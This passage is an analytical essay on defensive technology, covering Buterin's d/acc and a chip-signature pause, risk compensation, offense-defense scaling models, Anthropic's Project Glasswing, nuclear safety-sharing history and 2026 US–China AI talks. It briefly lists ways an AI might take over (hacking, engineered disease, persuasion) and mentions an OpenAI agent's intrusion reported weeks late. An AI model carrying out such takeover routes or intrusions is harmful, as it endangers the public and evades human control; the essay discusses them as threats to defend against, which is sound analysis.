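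The condition about power comes from an argument about places where attack is easy. People there face a constant risk of disaster until somebody offers to protect them, gains control and never gives it up. Where defence is easy, as it was for the Swiss in their mountains, small communities can stay safe without such a protector. Buterin therefore wants tools that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Clean air in a city's buildings protects residents whether or not the mayor is honest, whereas a missile-warning feed from an ally works only as long as the ally keeps sending it.

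This is nearly the opposite of relying on a careful leader. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Buterin explained how a small lead in AI could turn into control over everyone. If all AI systems grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If growth speeds up as systems improve, a small lead widens. Suppose one system starts at 1.1 and another at 1, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its level. After 0.8 units of time they reach about 9.2 and 5, and after 0.9 units they reach 110 and 10, so a 10 per cent lead has become an elevenfold one. Even good defensive tools might not be enough for a country that fell that far behind, so d/acc depends on the gap staying modest.

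The blog post *Beyond Defensive Technology* warns that decentralised AI, which Buterin's supporters tend to favour, could help people evade limits on training powerful models.

Tools that anyone can copy are also hard to sell at a profit. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen 2023) treats safety and security as public goods that markets undersupply. Buterin's work on this problem includes quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up small donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of their square roots. A project gets $10,000 if 100 people give a dollar each, but only $100 if one person gives $100. The formula rewards projects that many people want, and Buterin accepts the common criticism that this can become a popularity contest. For example, obscure software that thousands of other programs depend on may get nothing.

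### If there is no time to build defences

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that speeding up good technologies would be fine if strong AI were 50 years away, but that if human-level AI is about three years away and superintelligence another three, the world will not finish its defences in time and must also slow down dangerous work. His 2023 essay had offered no specific way to do that.

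The first of two measures Buterin suggested in 2025 is legal liability, so that anyone harmed by an AI system can sue its users or, if they cannot pay, the companies that provide or develop it. He would also consider making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI takes it over and does catastrophic damage with it. This would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their machines. But Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely culprits in an AI catastrophe, and a lawsuit would do little to restrain them.

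His stronger proposal is a way to pause. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip and need three signatures every week to keep running, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so nobody could switch off one country's machines without switching off everyone's. In an emergency, the scheme might cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

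Buterin contrasts this scheme with export controls, which assume that one side can be trusted and the other cannot. An equal pause is much less threatening, but it still favours the side that is ahead. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as a rival and both lose 90 per cent, the United States still has ten times as much, and the rival has lost time in which it might have caught up. The scheme also gives three institutions joint power over the world's AI, although none of them could use it to favour a friend, because everyone would stop if any one of the three withheld its signature.

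Buterin treats both measures as stopgaps, because he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of about five years earlier. The time gained would go towards defences against three ways an AI might take over: hacking computers, releasing an engineered disease, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other. He therefore sees the pause as a way to give the world time to carry out d/acc, not as a replacement for it.

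### When protection makes people bolder

Even a purely protective device can change how its owner behaves. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Economists call this risk compensation. Later studies found that the effect was often small. In 2003 Liran Einav and Alma Cohen found that seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant increase in deaths among people outside the car.

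A protection can harm others even if its owner behaves no differently. The forum post *Thinking Out Loud* mentions large cars, which shift the danger in a crash onto people in smaller ones, and flood barriers, which can increase erosion on neighbouring land.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* applies the idea of risk compensation to war. Like Cold War critics of shelters, it warns that better bunkers may embolden their owner or provoke an attack. Suppose a nuclear war between A and B would kill 100 million people in each country, and the chance of war is 1 per cent. A then builds shelters that would halve its own deaths, but its leaders become bolder and the chance of war rises to 1.5 per cent.

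| | Before the shelters | After the shelters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 1% | 1.5% |
| Expected deaths in A | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| Expected deaths in B | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 2,250,000 |

A has made its own people safer at the expense of B's without building any weapons. If the chance of war had more than doubled, A's people would have been less safe too. The harm depends on whether fear of the consequences was restraining the country that builds the defenses from going to war. That fear was not what restrained Switzerland, so its shelters did not do this harm.

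*Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests designing tools that work only in defence, such as bunkers that destroy themselves if their owner starts an illegitimate war, but says organisations probably wouldn't accept technology with that weakness built in. Somebody would also have to decide who had started the war.

A tool that doesn't threaten other countries can also endanger the people whose government uses it. The post defines defensive technology as technology that preserves the status quo, which is good only if the status quo is worth keeping. Its main example is research on making AI models resist jailbreaks, which stops criminals from misusing a model but also stops dissidents from tricking a dictator's surveillance system into ignoring them. Some defences could therefore reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of a permanent dystopia.

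### More effort can help the attacker first

Whether a technology favours defence may also depend on how much of it people use. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on flawed software. In both models, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find a share *p* of them, and defenders fix what they find. Attackers then know about 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) unfixed flaws. This number is small when neither side looks very hard, because attackers find few flaws. It grows when both look moderately hard, then falls close to zero when both find nearly everything, because defenders have fixed almost all the flaws.

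This assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a fraction *f*, the number becomes 100 × *p* × (1 − *fp*), and the result can be very different.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Open to attackers if defenders fix all they find | Open to attackers if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

The number of open flaws peaks when each side finds a share 1/(2*f*) of them. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, more searching never starts to help them. Even one open flaw may be enough for an intruder, so the defenders in the middle column may not be safe at 99 per cent.

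The model is pessimistic about defense in one way. Attackers and defenders who use the same AI system will tend to find the same flaws, so defenders who fix theirs will close more of the holes that attackers know about. The model is optimistic in another way, because a company can fix a flaw in its software while many customers never install the update.

### Four questions to ask about a protective tool

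The threat test asks whether a protection changes what its owner can do to others. Four more specific questions help to apply it:

1. Does the tool work against nature and accidents, or against people?
2. Does it protect equally whoever copies it?
3. Does it make attacking cheaper or safer for its owner?
4. Can outsiders check what it does?

The table applies them to eight technologies. Every entry is the author's own judgement, and several are open to dispute.

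| Technology | Against nature and accidents, or people? | Equal protection for whoever copies it? | Makes attack cheaper or safer? | Can outsiders check? | Author's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescopes that search for asteroids | Nature | Yes | Hardly | Yes, with their own telescopes | Shared |
| Clean indoor air | Both | Yes | Slightly, for somebody planning to release a germ | Yes | Shared |
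| Locks on nuclear warheads | Accidents and unauthorised use | Yes | Slightly, by making the weapons more dependable | Hardly | Mostly shared |
| Published encryption that resists quantum computers | People | Yes | Slightly, by hiding plans | Yes, anyone can test the method | Mostly shared |
| Patches for widely used software | People | Yes, once installed | No | Yes, if the code is open | Shared |
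| AI that finds software flaws | People | No, the side with more computing power gains more | Yes | Hardly | Depends on who has it and what they fix |
| Nuclear shelters for a whole population | Both | Yes | Yes, if the owner has nuclear weapons | Mostly | Depends on the owner |
| Missile shield for cities | Mostly people | No, it helps most against a small arsenal | Yes, by weakening retaliation | Only partly | Positional |

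The first question is a quick filter. A tool that works only against nature or accidents usually passes, though a powerful asteroid-deflection system can also endanger people. The third question matters most because a yes gives a rival a reason to respond.

The second question is less decisive than it looks, because shelters protect everyone who builds them, but two nuclear rivals with excellent shelters might both become readier to fight. The fourth matters most when the answer to the third is unclear, as in Jervis's cases where observers cannot tell defence from offence. A suspicious government can read the code of an open patch, but it has to take the owner's word for how a foreign AI model for finding software flaws is being used.

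All four questions concern relations between countries, or between a country and attackers, so none covers tools that protect a government from its own citizens. A jailbreak-proof surveillance system could pass all four and still help make a tyranny permanent.

### Letting chosen defenders go first

The most ambitious recent attempt to put defenders ahead began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. The programme gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding flaws in software (Anthropic, 2026), although Anthropic had not trained it for security work (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely (Nolan, 2026). In September, OpenAI similarly released GPT-6 Astra first to chosen defenders.

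The first Glasswing partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software development. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. IT Brief New Zealand's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (2026) reports that these organisations could scan their own systems and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

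Who gets access first can make a large difference. In the simplified model, suppose people with the new system find 90 of the 100 flaws, people without it find 50, and defenders fix every flaw they find.

| Who has the new system | Flaws open to attackers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 25 |
| Defenders only | 5 |
| Attackers only | 45 |
| Both | 9 |

Giving defenders early access to a model applies differential technology development to a single product, because whether the model is a defensive tool or a weapon depends on who gets it first.

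### What the defenders found

The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and 271 flaws in the Firefox web browser, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the start of June. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws. The October figure is not limited to serious flaws, so comparing the two totals doesn't show the rate of progress.

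Verified flaws also have to be fixed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that finding flaws is becoming less of a bottleneck, but that people still have to confirm each one, tell the software's maintainer, write a patch and get users to install it. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular warned in the article that companies unable to handle the volume of advisories would end up with "a giant backlog full of good intentions". Partners have begun using the model to write patches and check new software before release, which should help.

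The more useful figure would be the share of the 129,000 flaws that no longer exist on the machines people use. In the simplified model, searching harder can bring no benefit if fixing lags far behind finding. Patches can even add to the danger for people who are slow to install them, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch repaired.

### Who got access, and who did not

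In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with partners that included the US government. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company did not name the countries, but Mint, citing the *Financial Times*, lists Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries. The new members included Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

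Most of the countries on the list are American allies, and China and Russia are not on it, so access to the model is what economists call a club good. Allied governments and institutions had good reason to welcome it. The US government also tested the model, and *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the tests exposed weaknesses in secret American systems. A government could use the same model to look for such weaknesses in a rival's systems.

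That possibility should worry Beijing and Moscow. Anthropic's partners use the model for defensive work, but outsiders cannot confirm that nobody with access uses it to attack. Rivals must also consider that a future American government could order the company to help its spies. An invitation-only security programme also fits the *Global Times*' complaint about technological barriers.

Rivals still benefit from some of the work. If a partner repairs a flaw in Linux, anyone who uses Linux can install the patch, including Chinese banks and Russian hospitals. Mint quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the newer partners maintain code used by other organisations around the world, including governments. Anthropic also promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. By contrast, when JPMorganChase repairs a flaw in software that only it uses, the bank and its customers benefit. Chinese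 users are worst off when a flaw is in software used only in China, because no partner has a commercial reason to repair it and a foreign spy agency might have reasons to leave it open.

The restrictions may not last. In April unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, according to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'*. They reportedly only wanted to try it out, and Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond an outside supplier's systems. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. In the simplified model, the spread of such models raises the number of open flaws from 5 to 9, which is still better than the original 25 if defenders have used the time well.

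Anthropic has since replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access that security teams can apply for. It plans to release models of this class to everyone once its safeguards are strong enough. Wider access would reduce the advantage of the few given access, but it would give attackers more opportunities if the safeguards failed.

Project Glasswing fits Bostrom's version of the idea better than Buterin's. It puts defence ahead of attack, but it depends on one company choosing its partners well and on those partners behaving. It could come closer to shared protection without giving rivals the model. Anthropic or its partners could use Mythos to examine software that matters mainly to people in countries outside the programme, and privately report the flaws to its maintainers. A flaw report would help the recipient attack others much less than the model would. The maintainers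 could check the report independently, and the software's users would be safer whether or not they trusted the sender.

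## What happened when rivals tried to share protective technology?

Since the early 1960s, nuclear states have tried to make their enemies' weapons safer. Reporting a software flaw to a rival's engineers would be a modest version of this. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident, or a rogue officer had fired one, Americans might have thought a war was starting. Cooperation was still harder than it was against smallpox, because a device that makes a warhead safer sits inside the warhead, while a vaccine can be kept separate from any weapon.

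In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States has given this kind of help to some countries and refused it to others. He interviewed senior figures, searched archives and compared four cases.

| Recipient | Period | Technology | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Yes |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | No |
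| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | No |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Yes |

Earlier explanations focused on the giver's motives. A government may hold back because helping would seem like approval of the other country's nuclear weapons, or because it fears political damage. Ding accepts that motives matter but thinks the technology matters too. A government can share a basic device by passing on information about it, but sharing a complex one requires scientists from both countries to work together until they trust each other. This is because much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning experts learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down.

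### A lock on a bomb

A permissive action link is a lock that blocks a nuclear weapon's firing circuit until someone enters the right code, so a thief or disobedient officer who has the weapon can't set it off. American engineers developed the locks after congressmen toured NATO bases in Europe in 1960. Harold Agnew, a physicist who went with them, saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American soldier. President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe in 1962.

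A short code gives only modest protection. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, and a thief trying one every five seconds could get through them all in about 14 hours. Later locks used longer codes and disabled themselves after a few wrong attempts. A six-digit code has a million combinations, so a thief with ten attempts has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing it. He could also try to wire around the lock, so designers bury it deep in the bomb, where reaching it would probably wreck the weapon.

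Other devices guard against accidents. An environmental sensing device keeps a warhead from arming until the warhead has gone through the conditions of a real flight, such as the long acceleration of a rocket, so falling off a truck would not arm it.

### Why the idea travelled and the design did not

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave a public speech at the University of Michigan describing American precautions against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly so that Soviet officials would hear of them. The idea of a coded switch in the firing circuit is easy to explain, so Soviet designers could build a lock to suit their own weapons without visiting an American laboratory or showing Americans a Soviet warhead.

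An advanced lock is much harder to hand over. Engineers have to fit it to a particular warhead, so they need to know how the firing circuit runs and how someone might bypass the lock. If Americans did the fitting, they would learn where the other country's bomb was vulnerable. If they explained their own design instead, they would reveal how American bombs resist tampering, which would help a rival start to defeat the protection. A drawing would also leave out much of what the designers had learned from locks that failed.

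The recipient has to worry about hidden access. In 2007 *The New York Times* reported that Pakistani officials suspected an American lock might contain a secret switch that would let Washington disable their weapons. This fear is hard to remove because the more sophisticated a lock is, the harder it is for a foreign engineer to be sure of understanding every part. A country can avoid the problem by building its own lock from the idea alone.

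In the 1970s, American and French scientists found a way to cooperate that revealed less about American weapons. The French described what they were planning, and the Americans indicated whether the plans were on the right track without volunteering designs of their own. The French still had to describe their weapons, so this was only a partial solution.

Givers also feared that a country with safer weapons would handle them less cautiously, a form of risk compensation. Suppose a country stores its warheads apart from its missiles, and the chance of an unauthorised launch is 1 in 10,000 a year. Keeping them joined and ready to fire would raise the chance to 1 in 500, which its leaders consider too high. Locks that remove nine-tenths of the danger would lower that to 1 in 5,000. If the leaders accept this and join the warheads to the missiles, the risk is twice what it was before they had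 locks. But if they would have joined them anyway, the locks cut the risk to a tenth of what it would have been. The giver has to guess whether the country would have joined them without the locks.

### Russia, China and Pakistan

When the Soviet Union broke up, Americans feared that somebody would steal a Russian warhead or the material to make one. Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement from 1994 to 2005. They agreed beforehand on what each side could reveal, and concentrated on procedures and general techniques instead of the designs of particular weapons. Related work dealt with how to inspect a warhead without learning its secrets. At Los Alamos in 2000, American scientists showed Russian visitors a system that measured the plutonium in a closed container and displayed only red or green lights.

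The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a summary of a 2014 conference of experts and policymakers, reports that security at Russian nuclear sites improved dramatically over two decades, though significant weaknesses remained. One participant estimated that effective security is 80 per cent culture and 20 per cent equipment. If that is roughly right, most of what the Americans had to offer was knowledge that people pass on in person.

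Cooperation with China was narrower. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and safety and was eager to learn. The two countries' weapons laboratories began exchanges in 1994, and American and Chinese experts jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material. But the United States did not share its advanced locks, and *The New York Times* reported that officials feared teaching China too much about American weapons. The laboratory exchanges ended in 1999 after the Cox Report, the product of a congressional inquiry, accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

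Some contact survived. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford University worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as security against nuclear terrorism. Terrorism was a safer subject than warheads because neither government wanted terrorists to succeed.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one, and the Bush administration spent nearly $100 million on Pakistan's nuclear security. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles and training, among other things, but the United States did not share its advanced locks. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons have their own code locks. If so, Pakistan received the idea without the American design, as the Soviet Union had.

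### Complexity or motive?

Ding's explanation is hard to separate from the older ones with only four cases, because several things differed at once. When the United States shared complex technology with Russia, it had an unusually strong motive and relatively little to lose. Russia already had thousands of warheads, and its designers had little to learn from Americans about making them destructive. China's arsenal was smaller and less advanced, so China might have gained more from the same help. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five states it recognises as nuclear-armed to help anyone else make nuclear weapons. Pakistan is not one of the five, so American lawyers had an objection to helping it that did not apply to Russia.

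Motive alone doesn't seem to explain the Soviet case, since the United States shared the idea of the lock at about the time of the Cuban missile crisis. Ding can argue that sharing was possible because the idea was simple. A defender of the older view can reply that the United States gave up little by sharing a simple idea, so its motive to share easily outweighed its motive to withhold. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in this case.

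Pakistan is a better test because the American motive grew much stronger in 2001 while the technology stayed just as complex. The United States was willing to pay for almost everything except the locks, which is roughly what Ding would expect where scientists had not built up trust. The test is imperfect because the treaty and the fear of revealing American secrets also remained.

China is a harder case for Ding's argument, because its laboratories worked with American ones for about five years. He can fairly say that these contacts were shallow compared with the Russian programme, but he needs a measure of depth that doesn't depend on whether sharing followed. Governments also decide whether their weapons scientists may meet, so close technical cooperation may be partly a result of the governments' motives. None of the four cases involves a simple device that the United States refused to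 share, so they can't show how much simplicity matters by itself.

The cautious reading is that rivals need a motive to share and that, for complex devices, a motive is not enough. This is a weaker claim than saying technology decides the outcome, but it is useful because a government that waits for a crisis before letting its scientists meet may be unable to help when it wants to.

### Reagan's offer

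The most ambitious offer by one rival to share protective technology with another never led to technical work. Ronald Reagan told Soviet leaders several times that the United States would share the missile shield it was trying to develop. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he compared it to the gas masks that countries kept after agreeing not to use poison gas. He argued that once both sides had destroyed their missiles, the shield would protect them both against anyone who cheated.

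Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. The United States would not share oil equipment, machine tools or even dairy machinery, he said, so sharing the shield would be "a second American revolution". He had good reason to doubt the offer, because engineers would have needed many years to build the shield, Reagan had little more than two years left in office, and no president could oblige his successors to give the Soviet Union some of the world's most advanced military technology.

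Sharing the shield might not have made the two countries safer even if every later president had kept the promise. In the earlier illustration, a shield that stops 80 per cent of warheads reduces the retaliation after a surprise attack from 30 warheads to 6. If both countries have that shield, each can land only 6 warheads after the other strikes first, so each has more to fear from a surprise attack than if neither had a shield. Reagan's gas mask analogy makes sense in a world with almost no missiles left, but Soviet planners worried about the transition to that world.

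Ding's theory explains why a willing giver might be unable to help. Gorbachev's answer suggests that the recipient may not believe the offer in the first place.

### Measuring each other's explosions

A less ambitious project succeeded two years later. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and American officials suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit. They judged the size of the tests from seismic waves, which travel better through rock in eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviets tested, than through rock in Nevada. By common estimates, a 150-kiloton explosion registers about magnitude 6.1 at the Soviet site and 5.7 in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet signal would conclude that the bomb was about three times the legal size.

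Private scientists began the work in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Soviet nuclear test site. The governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada in August and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan in September. The Americans preferred to measure with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the rate at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

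Each side brought its own instruments, so neither had to trust a device the other had built. The visits were reciprocal, and neither side had to reveal how its bomb was made. Both sides also got a reliable measurement to calibrate their seismic readings, which neither could easily have obtained alone. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules for verification. The experiment also introduced weapons scientists who later worked together on warhead safety.

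### What separated success from failure

In the attempts that worked, the giver gained from the recipient's greater safety even if the rivalry continued, and the shared technology did little to help anyone escape retaliation. The recipient could also build or check its own version, as Soviet engineers could with the lock and both teams could in 1988. Where the technology was too complicated for that, as in much of the work with Russia, scientists had years to learn what they could safely tell each other. Reagan's offer had none of these advantages, though he may have been sincere.

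Good conditions at the start did not make cooperation last. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share warnings of missile launches. It never opened, largely because the governments could not agree on tax and legal liability. The warhead work had similar problems. According to the Stanley Foundation, the agreement covering it expired in 2013, and its narrower replacement left out Russia's defence ministry. This ended all cooperation on the security of warheads. Russia declined further American support for nuclear security after 2014, when the conflict in Ukraine had made relations much worse.

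Some of the resentment predated the conflict. American officials often insisted on visiting Russian sites to check the work they had paid for, which Russian officials had never liked. Some participants in the 2014 conference thought the visits might have been more acceptable if Russian experts had been given equal access to American sites. Several also questioned the American approach of cutting off cooperation Russia wanted, such as on nuclear energy and science, while hoping to continue the nuclear security work the United States wanted.

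### The United States and China talk about AI

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without reaching an agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement resembles the simplest kind of sharing in Ding's cases, because each side could adopt the idea without learning anything about the other's systems. It also required little change, as neither side had proposed to let a machine decide. But it included no way to verify compliance, and an outsider could hardly tell how much a president's advisers relied on software.

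Trade officials took the next step, discussing AI on 21 September during consultations on the economy and trade (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Days later, after Xi met Donald Trump in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

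On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi also joined Vladimir Putin in repeating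 Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had reached a new agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer than the 2024 statement, because "major" and "involved" could mean many things. For example, a commander who had thirty seconds to approve a machine's plan would count as involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations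 under the pressure of war.

### Which of the nuclear conditions are present?

Compared with the nuclear cases, the AI talks in late 2026 present a mixed picture. The judgements in the table are the author's own.

| Condition in the nuclear cases | US–China talks on AI |
|---|---|
| Each side gains if the other has fewer accidents | Present, and both governments acknowledge shared risks |
| Some useful ideas are easy to pass on | Present, for example how to report an incident or what to test before release |
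| Scientists have worked together for years | Partly present, since academics often write papers together but developers of the most advanced models have much less contact |
| The recipient can build or check its own version | Present for published methods and code, mostly missing for trained models |
| Both sides agree on what each may see | Missing from the published accounts |
| Quarrels on other subjects can't easily stop the work | Missing |

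The last row may matter most in the near future. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng set up the AI dialogue. They also manage the trade dispute between the two countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Spying allegations involving the chipmaker Nvidia emerged the same month, and China's foreign ministry called them groundless. Accusations of espionage helped end the laboratory exchanges in 1999, after five years. The AI dialogue is a few months old, and the trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027.

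Bessent's list of subjects is sensible by the standard of Ding's cases. Rivals can share the idea of testing a model before release as easily as the idea of a lock, and Bucknall and colleagues consider protocols among the safest areas for rivals to cooperate on. The exact test that brings out a model's ability to attack a power grid is more like an advanced lock, because explaining the test means explaining how to get that ability out of the model. Ding's explanation suggests that officials could exchange the general idea fairly soon, while sharing the exact test would need engineers who had worked together for years.

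### Where the comparison breaks down

In the nuclear cases, the people who knew how to protect the weapons worked for governments or government-controlled laboratories. Most of the equivalent knowledge about AI belongs to private companies. Bessent can offer China an exchange of testing practices, but many of those practices belong to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have commercial secrets to protect as well as national ones. A government also can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. OpenAI told Australia about its agent's intrusion 12 weeks after it happened, and an incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be of little use if American or Chinese companies were as slow to tell their own governments.

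One advantage of private ownership is that companies and universities can approach each other without waiting for a summit, as the American environmental group did in 1986. They would still have to follow export controls, and Chinese companies would probably need their government to tolerate the contact.

Safety software is also harder to contain than a weapon lock. Somebody had to build each lock and fit it to a weapon, but anyone who receives the software can pass it on within seconds to people the giver never considered. The giver can't take it back or restrict it to one purpose. Locks don't make a weapon's explosion more powerful, whereas a method such as reinforcement learning from human feedback can make a model more useful for everything, including military work.

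Copying also has benefits. If an American laboratory publishes the code of a testing tool, Chinese engineers can read it, change it and run it on their own machines, which answers much of the worry Pakistan had about a sealed American lock. They can't check a trained model as thoroughly, because nobody can yet inspect its billions of parameters and rule out hidden behaviour. So a rival would have more reason to accept a tool it can read than a model its owner describes as safe.
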